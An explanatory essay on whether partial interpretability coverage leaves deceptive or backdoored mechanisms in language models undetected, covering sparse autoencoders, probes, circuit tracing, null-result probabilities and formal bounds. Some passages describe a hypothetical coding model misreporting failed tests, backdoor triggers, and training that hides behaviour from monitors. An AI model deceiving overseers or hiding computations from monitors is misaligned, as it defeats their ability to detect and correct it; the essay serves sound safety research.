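# Whether incomplete interpretability leaves safety-relevant model mechanisms unexamined

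## What interpretability methods read from a model and what they leave over

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and anyone with its files can read every parameter set in training and every intermediate result computed on the way to a given output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but doubts that anyone could use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

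Interpretability methods turn some of this record into statements that a person can test, for example that a model represents Texas as an intermediate step in answering a question about Dallas. The rest remains unexplained, and people who want to use these methods for AI safety disagree about how much that matters. The unexplained part might be harmless, or it might contain a mechanism (an internal computation that produces some behaviour) for deceiving users or pursuing a hidden goal.

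### Activations, features and superposition

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the mid-sized open models that many researchers study, an activation is a few thousand numbers long. Attention heads carry information from one token's activation to another's, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform each token's activation separately. Researchers mostly think of an activation of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space.

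A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the line needing to end in a rhyme. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the further the activation reaches in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decided against defining features as the properties humans can understand, because a model that predicts protein structures might pick up a chemical regularity that nobody yet understands. A complete list of a model's features could therefore include some that people have no words for.

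A neuron is a single entry in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes a model harder to read than it would be if each feature had its own neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Its input x is a list of feature values. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and the network reconstructs the input as y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets and ReLU sets negative values to zero. They gave the network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important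 at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent four times out of five, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement correctly identifies a single active feature but can fail when two are active. The five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two have readings of about −0.81, although all four are absent. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets these four readings to zero. When two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, and the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The same offset and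 ReLU then set both active features to zero and leave only the absent one with a positive reading.

Representing more features than a model has dimensions is still useful because sparse features are rarely active at the same time, and because larger spaces have room for more features with little overlap. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

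It is less settled whether large language models do the same. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features. They also doubt the strong form of the linear picture, in which every feature is a direction, because researchers have found features that lie on circles and other curved shapes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes how a network in the toy model may represent all the features in its data or drop some of them, depending on its width and on the data. A dropped feature leaves nothing hidden in the network, so the concern is with features that a model represents but an analyst's tool misses.

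### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on a large sample of activations taken at one place in the model. The SAE first encodes an activation x by multiplying it by a matrix and adding an offset, which gives one score for each entry, or latent, in a long dictionary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries 64 times as long as the activation for the small model Pythia-70M and 8 times as long for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

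Then it throws nearly all the scores away. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold that it has learned for that latent. Finally it decodes. Each latent i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and the SAE adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each multiplied by its score fᵢ(x), plus a constant b. The result, x̂, is the SAE's version of the activation, and the reconstruction error ε(x) is the difference between the real activation and that version:

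x = x̂ + ε(x), where x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b

This identity holds however bad the SAE is, because ε(x) is simply whatever remains.

Training pushes the error down while keeping the description short. In the general form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give, the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + S(f(x)),

the squared length of the error plus a sparsity term. In the original design S is a constant λ times the sum of the scores. In a JumpReLU SAE it is λ times the number of scores that are not zero, and a TopK SAE needs no such term because k already caps the number. The two halves of the objective pull against each other. With λ at zero, an SAE could copy x almost perfectly using thousands of latents that mean nothing in particular. Raise λ and the description gets shorter while the error grows. Some error is therefore there by design, and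 more comes from features for which the dictionary has no entry. Engels and colleagues call the leftover "dark matter", and in real models it is far from negligible.

The objective rewards only copying the activation, not whether the latents match the model's own features or whether later layers use them. In the pentagon example, suppose an SAE has learned four of the five directions and only the fifth feature is on. If the SAE may use one latent, its best reconstruction sets a neighbour to 0.31 and leaves about 90% of the activation's squared length in ε(x), so an analyst can see that something is missing. If it may use two latents, it can set both neighbours to 1.62 and reproduce the activation exactly. The error is then zero, but the description lists two absent features and omits the one that is present.

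To label a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it scores highest and write a short description of what they have in common, or have a language model write it. Marks and colleagues also used the words a latent causes the model to predict. These labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has absorbed part of the S latent's direction. They also report that two SAEs with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half their latents. At least some latents therefore reflect the SAE as much as the model.

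### Probes, interventions and circuits

A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier provides a direction in activation space and a score for each new activation. A probe takes little compute because it does not have to account for the rest of the activation, but it finds only what somebody thought to look for. High accuracy means that the information is present, although the model may not use it.

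In ablation, a researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and records the change in some measure of the model's output on a set of inputs. A large change is good evidence that the component matters on those inputs. No change is weaker evidence that it does not matter, because other components sometimes take over its functions, an effect called self-repair.

Steering adds a direction v to a model's activations, whereas ablation removes something from the model. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE latent, or the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength, and reads the resulting text. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model write French, that direction influences the choice of language. Other directions may also influence it, and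 steering may work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. Finding one takes a set of prompts, a numerical measure of the behaviour, and a cut-off below which a component does not count. Marks and colleagues studied how models match verbs to subjects, using pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measuring how far the model favours "is" over "are". The components could be SAE latents or error nodes, an error node being the reconstruction error treated as one more, unlabelled, component. They scored each circuit C on its faithfulness:

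faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average of the measure when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, m(M) is the same average for the whole model, and m(∅) is the average when every component is set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. The completeness test does the reverse, removing the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives in the rest of the model. Keeping a circuit small enough to read lowers its faithfulness. For one of the harder sentence types, the Pythia-70M circuit kept small enough to label by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

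An attribution graph is a diagram of how active latents and error nodes contributed to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict an MLP block's output instead of reconstructing an activation. Given a prompt, an output token to explain and a trained transcoder, the method draws arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active latents to the output, each weighted by its direct contribution. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

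Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the real model and activated California ones, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the Texas step, but the researchers selected this example from their successes. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

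### Four ways a mechanism can go unexamined

Shrinking the reconstruction error deals directly with only one of the ways in which a mechanism can escape these tools.

The obvious possibility is that the mechanism lies in the error itself. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request for malware typed in scrambled capitals. Almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph contained latents for refusal but no path connecting them to the request. The prompt was out of distribution, meaning unlike the text on which the transcoder had trained. People who attack models write odd prompts on purpose, so a tool's failure on such prompts matters for safety.

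A mechanism can also be in a latent that is unlabelled or mislabelled. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer, while a latent with an innocent description contributes to deception. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are typically much too coarse for what the latents actually respond to. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" latent would be active on all twelve, but they found no latent that was.

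Interpretability methods can also label a model's parts reasonably well without tracing how they interact. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three dates, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked (B), 1945. According to the attribution graph, it did so because a latent for tokens following "(b)" was active on that option. This is true but nearly useless as an explanation, because the model selects 1945 through attention, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. Further investigation found three latents that fire on the correct answer. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when they matter to the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, so explaining an invented answer requires explaining why those latents were off.

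Lastly, researchers may not have analysed the inputs on which the mechanism acts. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and a circuit covers the kind of prompts used to find it. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a particular year. Every analysis of prompts without the trigger could have no error, correct labels and every interaction traced, and still miss the behaviour. The remedy is to increase coverage (the share of a model's features, computations or behaviours that somebody has examined) rather than to improve the dictionary.

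### Two claims

The unexplained part of a model is everything that a method explains wrongly or not at all. Arguments about it tend to conflate two claims. The causal claim is that the unexplained part changes the model's outputs. The safety claim is that some of those changes matter for safety, for example because they produce deception or switch off a refusal.

Researchers can test whether reconstruction error affects a model's behaviour by removing the error and leaving the rest in place. Marks and colleagues found that doing so can badly disrupt a model, but this does not show that the error contains safety-relevant mechanisms. Much of what a model computes on any one token is routine. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, many of the active latents represent only that the text is about maths, or raise the probability of *some* number coming next. The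 model needs these latents, but they do not explain how it arrives at the sum. If the reconstruction error consists mostly of similar routine computation, removing it would badly disrupt the output, yet an auditor looking for deception could ignore it without missing anything relevant.

Models also tend to reach an output by several routes at once, so a harmful computation that lies partly in the error may also leave traces in well-labelled latents or in activations that a probe can classify. A safety gap exists only if the unexplained part has a harmful effect and no sign of it appears anywhere people look, including in behavioural testing, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

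Averages can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding mechanisms that rarely act. If a mechanism acts on one token in a million and the SAE misses it completely, the unexplained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce) rises by about one part in a million, which is too little to notice. A tiny average effect on ordinary text therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on rare inputs, and evidence on the safety claim has to come from tests for particular harmful behaviours.

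## The argument that partial coverage is a safety gap, and the replies

Some researchers initially hoped for complete coverage. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested that listing every feature in a model might let people rule out whole classes of behaviour, such as deliberate deception, and catch dangers nobody had thought to test for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream.

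### Enumerative safety

A list of features is attractive because it is finite. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that a claim such as "a model will never lie" covers every possible input, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. Nobody can try every input, but if a model produces all its behaviour by combining features, then examining every feature is, in a sense, examining all the behaviour, including behaviour on prompts that nobody has written yet. Olah, who started much of this line of research, called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

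A list of features would not be enough by itself, because a deception feature does not prove that the model deceives anyone. A model that can summarise a spy novel has to represent deception somehow. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code that influence the model's outputs in the expected ways, but cautions that their mere existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Elhage and colleagues had already seen this difficulty and proposed a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. An analyst needs both the complete list of features and knowledge of how they interact to check that claim.

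Analysts also can't easily tell when the list of features is complete, because under superposition they can't work out the number of features by counting neurons. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that over 30 million features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. By those figures, the list was about 3% complete.

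Some critics doubt that even a complete list of features would be enough, because a model can mislead people without using any feature that deserves the label "deception". Suppose a coding model works faster when its reports go through without questions. It might learn to avoid wordings that lead to questions, which happen to be the ones that mention failed tests. Each step uses ordinary features, such as those for delays, phrasing and test results, so an auditor with a complete and correct list could look up every one and see nothing wrong. The problem lies in how the model combines them, and there are vastly more combinations than features.

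### The argument in five steps

Since nobody has a complete list, the practical question is what an incomplete one is worth. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the "partial coverage issue" and give a hypothetical case. A team reports that it found no deception circuit, but its analysis covered only 30% of the model's computations, so the circuit may be in the other 70%. The argument that this is a safety gap runs as follows:

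1. An interpretability analysis examines only part of a model.
2. If the model has a harmful mechanism, it could be in the part that nobody examined.
3. Finding nothing in the examined part is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such mechanism.
4. Other methods, such as behavioural testing, would not reliably find the mechanism either.
5. Anyone who decides whether to release a powerful model needs strong evidence that the mechanism is absent.

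Hardly anyone disputes that coverage is partial today, and Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect it to stay partial. A network's computations are spread over many components, and an explanation that people can follow simplifies them and so loses information. Nobody can say how much is lost, because measuring the loss would require understanding the original network, and people simplified it because they couldn't understand it in full.

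Even the parts of a model that have been examined may be less well understood than they appear. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained to do group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team reverse-engineered the networks and explained the algorithm they had learned. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. A third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that incorporated them. It is reasonable to expect more revisions of this kind for language models, which are far larger and whose task has no exact mathematical description.

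Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the main difficulty is proving that a mechanism is absent. If researchers find what looks like a deception mechanism, they can amplify or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. If they find nothing, they have nothing to test, and they can't tell whether the model lacks such a mechanism or the search missed it. Nanda asked whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could trust a search that found nothing. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) than to show that it isn't.

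Analysts who use an SAE or a transcoder search a stand-in that may not work the way the model does. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the stand-in may therefore still exist in the model. A team can properly report only that it did not find the mechanism in the stand-in.

### What a null result is worth

The strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the harmful mechanism was to begin with, how much of the model the search covered, and how reliably it could detect the mechanism in the parts it covered.

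Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful mechanism, and analysts examine 30% of each model. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, it lies in the examined part in 30 of the 100 harmful models. If the analysts recognise nine out of ten harmful mechanisms they examine and never raise a false alarm, they catch 27 harmful models and pass the other 73, along with all 900 harmless ones. Of the 973 models that pass, 73 are harmful, so passing lowers the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to about 7.5%.

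In general, let p be the probability of a harmful mechanism before the search, c the coverage, and d the chance of recognising the mechanism if it is in the examined part. The probability that the model has the mechanism even though the search found nothing is

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd).

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.9, raising coverage from 30% to 95% lowers the result from 7.5% to 1.6%. At the 3% coverage that Amodei's figures imply, it is 9.8%, so the analysts have learned almost nothing from the search. Complete coverage still leaves 1.1%, because the analysts fail to recognise one in ten of the mechanisms they examine. Getting from 10% to 0.1% requires the product cd to reach about 0.991, so coverage and recognition must both be above 99%.

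The starting figure of 10% is only an example, and reasonable people could choose one ten times higher or lower. The coverage figure is even less reliable. Barez and colleagues' hypothetical assumes that coverage can be measured, but in practice a team can count the latents it has inspected and not the features it has missed. If the model has a backdoor, a team can cover every feature and still observe none of the relevant behaviour because it never tries the trigger.

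The result depends most, though, on the assumption that a mechanism is as likely to be in any portion of the examined part as in an equal portion of the rest. Without that assumption, the formula has to replace c, the share of the model that the analysts examined, with the probability that the mechanism is in the examined part, and the two may be very different. The table shows the probability that remains after a search finds nothing, again with p = 0.1 and d = 0.9, if an examined portion is ten times as likely, equally likely, or one tenth as likely to contain the mechanism as an unexamined portion of the same size.

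| Coverage | Ten times as likely inside | Equally likely | Ten times as likely outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The value of a partial search depends a good deal on where a harmful mechanism would be. Searching 30% of a model in which harmful mechanisms tend to be easy to find is more useful than searching 95% of a model in which they tend to be hard to find.

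### Where a harmful mechanism would be

Deception may be in the part of a model that people can read. Nanda pictures a language model as some clean structure together with a long, messy tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean structure, though he said he couldn't be sure. The guess is plausible because, to deceive someone over a long conversation, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the other person believes and what it has already told them. It needs the same abilities to write fiction, teach or negotiate, so training is likely to develop them well, and an SAE is most likely to learn features that, like these, come up in many kinds of text.

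If that is right, a decent approximation might be enough. Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and summarised the hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures give an 81% chance of detecting any one concept at a given moment. If a deception requires three concepts and the chances of detecting each are independent, researchers would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

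That calculation is too optimistic in two ways. Detecting one of the three concepts does not establish deception, since a model that represents what the user believes is usually just being helpful. The two 90% figures also describe different kinds of failure. If a tool misses a concept one time in ten at random, analysts will almost certainly find it after a few searches, but no number of searches will find a concept that the dictionary lacks. For a mechanism that depends on one concept, the chance of a miss therefore never falls below the 10% chance that the dictionary lacks it.

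The opposite case, that harm is more likely to be in the unexplained part, starts from the fact that training adjusts every parameter that affects the model's performance, including those whose effects an SAE leaves in its error. What looks like noise to an analyst may therefore contribute to the model's performance. This is a good reason not to assume that the leftover is inert, but it gives little reason to think that harm is concentrated there, because the same training shaped the parts that the SAE reproduces well. Somebody who already believes that a model is hostile throughout will expect hostility everywhere in it, not just in the leftover. On this argument alone, the middle column of the table still looks right.

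The argument is much stronger when developers train a model against what their interpretability tools detect. Suppose a behaviour earns the model reward in training, but developers penalise it whenever a tool detects it. Training can lower the penalty by removing the behaviour, or by moving the computation behind it to where the tool doesn't detect it. Both count as success by the developers' measure. In experiments, models have kept an unwanted behaviour after training stopped a monitor from detecting it.

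In the example of 1,000 models, analysts with 95% coverage catch 85 or 86 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same tools, the share of released models that are harmful depends on what happens to the ones caught. If the developers scrap them and release only the models that passed, 1.6% of the released models are harmful. If they instead keep training each caught model until it passes, and in half the cases this hides the mechanism rather than removing it, all 1,000 models pass and 5.7% are harmful. If the extra training hides the mechanism every time, 10% are harmful, the same as before testing, so passing the test is no evidence that a model is safe.

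Some safety researchers regard training against interpretability tools as off limits, so that at least one test stays independent of training. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, disagrees. It wants to use interpretability to steer training, which it calls intentional design, and compares present methods to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company is arguing for its own product, but it has a point, because developers who don't look inside a model during training still change what is inside without seeing how. The disagreement depends on how often training with these tools removes a mechanism rather than just hiding it, which could vary by technique. It also matters whether developers keep a second tool that they don't use in training.

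### Whether other methods cover the gap

People on both sides of the wider debate support the step in the argument about other methods. Amodei thinks behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit in particular, because deceit involves behaving well in front of the people who are checking. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be of some use but is obviously unreliable. Nanda agreed that behavioural, or black-box, methods have deep flaws, but he objected that people who point this out often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also miss things, and he saw no reason to think interpretability's problems are easier to solve.

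Black-box methods also include much more than asking a model about its intentions. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or edit that reasoning and see what happens. They can ask the same question of many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that would tempt a model with bad intentions to act on them. Some of these methods may stop working, because future models might do more of their reasoning in activations instead of words, and current models already represent a good deal about their own situation. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda gave the example of a model knowing that someone is probably monitoring its written reasoning.

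No single method has to cover every mechanism if several methods miss different ones. In the same interview Nanda called for a portfolio of techniques, and described himself as a convert to linear probes, which he finds simple, boring and effective. A probe takes little enough compute that developers can run it all the time and use it to trigger checks that take more.

How much a second method adds depends on how many of the same harmful models both methods miss. The search with 30% coverage catches 27 of the 100 harmful models. If a behavioural test catches 50 and the two are independent, 36 or 37 harmful models pass both, and 3.9% of the models that pass are harmful. If the test already catches all 27 that the search finds, the search adds nothing and the figure is 5.3%. If the two never catch the same model, it is 2.5%. There is some reason to hope that the two miss different models, because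 a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it may still have activations that reveal it is harmful. But the methods could also come to miss more of the same models. Inspecting a billion features would require AI systems rather than people, and Olah worried that many ways of making such systems trustworthy would correlate the failures of interpretability with those of other safety methods.

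Developers can also try to rely less on detection. AI control researchers assume that a model might be working against its developers, and they design the surrounding system to limit the damage it could do. If that succeeds, an undetected mechanism is less dangerous, whether or not it is in the explained part of the model. Interpretability may also be less useful than other evidence for some tasks after detection. A company that finds deception in a model's activations still has to convince other people, and a recorded example of the model doing something harmful is likely to be more persuasive than a diagram of latents.

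A more radical suggestion is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the last 0.1%, along with any mechanism hidden there. This would work well with an explanation that good, but existing ones fall far short even for small parts of models. An SAE's version of an activation also includes the exact strength of every latent, and those numbers may carry information that the latents' labels leave out. A replacement built from such pieces could therefore reproduce the hidden mechanism. Unless somebody can put a mathematical limit on what the unexplained remainder does, the proposal requires a complete and correct explanation, which researchers don't yet have.

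### How much understanding to aim for

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about what to do, because they want different things from interpretability. Amodei wants a diagnostic tool, like an MRI scanner, that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model. He would bet strongly on getting there within five to ten years, but he fears this will be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems in total ignorance of how they work. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he called on other companies and academics to do more interpretability research.

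Amodei also says that the race between interpretability and AI progress is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. The formula supports this, as long as harmful mechanisms aren't concentrated outside the examined part. With the same starting figures as before, each extra percentage point of coverage lowers the remaining probability by roughly 0.09 of a percentage point, whether coverage rises from 3% to 4% or from 90% to 91%. Any increase in coverage therefore reduces the risk, but getting it below 0.1% requires almost complete coverage.

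In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks claims that this programme is dead are exaggerated, and points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful, including work on models trained to have few connections. The first benefit he names is that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on.

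Olah gives a related reason to start from a model's small parts rather than from the safety question. A model contains many computations that correlate with any plausible guess, so people who look for something specific often find illusory evidence of it. His example is an image model with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a detector for dog heads in the next. A linear probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog detector, although that layer has only the features that the next layer combines into one. Probes for deception could mislead people in the same way.

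Google DeepMind's interpretability team has instead turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, a change it announced in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now tries to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of highly capable AI, chooses those it is well suited to, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run on today's models. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only once those have failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

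A proxy task lets researchers find out that they are wrong, which a search for complete understanding often doesn't. But somebody has to think of the task. A team can keep improving a detector for the kinds of deception it has examples of, but the detector's scores won't show whether it would catch a kind the team hasn't imagined. Listing every feature was originally meant, in part, to catch those unimagined kinds. The pragmatic programme therefore leaves that part of the gap open, on the view that nobody was about to close it anyway. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with seeing that progress requires grounding in actual behaviour and data.

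Sceptics go further and doubt that interpretability deserves so much of the effort. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that researchers in the field are used to scepticism or dismissal, even as their successes multiply. The sceptical argument most relevant to coverage concerns the computing and time it would take. Barez and colleagues note that training one type of transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, can already take thousands of GPU-hours. They also report the view that requiring complete understanding before release may be impractical or even counterproductive, because it would delay useful applications and the real-world feedback that safety research needs. On this view, partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may already be good enough for general AI services.

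Barez and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They suggest that developers should generally be free to release AI services that meet carefully defined practical thresholds, without waiting for full transparency. But they make an exception for high-stakes domains, where an undetected mechanism for deception would do the most damage. The cost argument is persuasive for a customer-service chatbot, but much less so for a model that a company would trust to run its own safety research.

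## Mathematical attempts to bound what the unexplained part can do

If developers could prove that the unexplained part of a model hardly affects its output, they would not need to understand that part. They would have to specify an output, a set of inputs and a limit, then prove that the unexplained part changes the output by no more than that limit on every one of those inputs. Unlike a search that finds nothing, such a proof would not depend on guesses about where a harmful mechanism might be.

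### Bounds for one layer and for many

The easiest output to bound is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, such as a linear probe's score. Since an activation is the SAE's version plus the reconstruction error, x = x̂ + ε, a score with weights w is w·x̂ + w·ε, and the error's contribution obeys

|w·ε| ≤ ‖w‖‖ε‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖ε‖ are the lengths of the two vectors.

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the error has length 0.5, the error can change the score by at most 2.5. An error of (0.3, 0.4) changes it by the full 2.5, while an error of (0.4, −0.3), which has the same length, doesn't change it at all. Suppose the model refuses a request whenever the score is above zero. If the explained part contributes 4, the full score is at least 1.5, so the model will refuse. If the explained part contributes only 2, the full score could be anywhere from −0.5 to 4.5, so the bound can't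 determine whether the model will refuse.

Researchers can compute w·ε directly for any input they have already run, so the bound is useful only for inputs they have not run. Applying it to those inputs requires a maximum for ‖ε‖ over all of them. Testing an SAE on a sample of text gives only an average error, which does not limit the error on an unusual prompt.

The bound is also very pessimistic. In an activation of 2,500 numbers, an error in a random direction would typically change the score by about a fiftieth of the maximum (1/√2500). But an SAE's errors are not random, so they could change the score by more than this.

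Worst-case bounds become much more pessimistic over many layers. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by at most 0.1, and each layer can at most double any error it receives. After n layers the worst-case error is 0.1 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is 0.7 after three layers, about 102 after ten and more than 100,000 after twenty. In a real model many of these errors may shrink or cancel, but proving this requires knowing how the layers interact, and the explanation often lacks that information.

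### Proofs about small networks

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtained guarantees for circuits in small image classifiers. The usual way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time, keeping each removal if the output stays close to the full model's on some sample inputs. They replaced the sample check with a verifier, a program that runs the circuit and the model side by side and proves that their outputs stay within a set tolerance for every image close to the samples. In a classifier of handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by sampling met this standard. All of the verified circuits met it, and they were slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13.

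Their other test is even closer to the guarantee described above. It lets the omitted components take any values they could have across a range of inputs, rather than setting them to zero, and requires the output to stay within the tolerance throughout. Of the digit circuits found by setting omitted components to zero, 58% passed. However, verification took ten minutes or more per circuit, against less than a second for sampling, and existing verifiers cannot handle the largest models. The proofs also cover only images close to the ones supplied, so they would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger looks quite different.

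In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought guarantees that cover every possible input. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and requires no understanding of the network. It would not work for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

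An explanation can make the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used this structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the others. The proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

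Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and their guarantees are weaker:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the path that skips the attention head | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation's error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

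The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because these proofs must assume that the unexplained parts take the worst possible values. The last two rows use the same explanation, and almost all of the difference between their guarantees comes from how tightly each proof limits the leftover error.

Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of unexplained errors the main obstacle. The attention head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices together, and in the product that preference is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Approximating the product by that one pattern therefore leaves little error. A proof that approximates each matrix separately needs less computation, but it must assume that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude above the true error,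 so the guarantee is worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a neural network. If so, even someone who understood every meaningful mechanism in a deep model might be unable to prove much about it.

A guarantee of average accuracy also doesn't rule out rare harmful behaviour. An accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a harmful behaviour may need only one input to trigger it. The method could in principle prove other properties, but someone would first have to define them formally, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" and very hard for "does not deceive the user".

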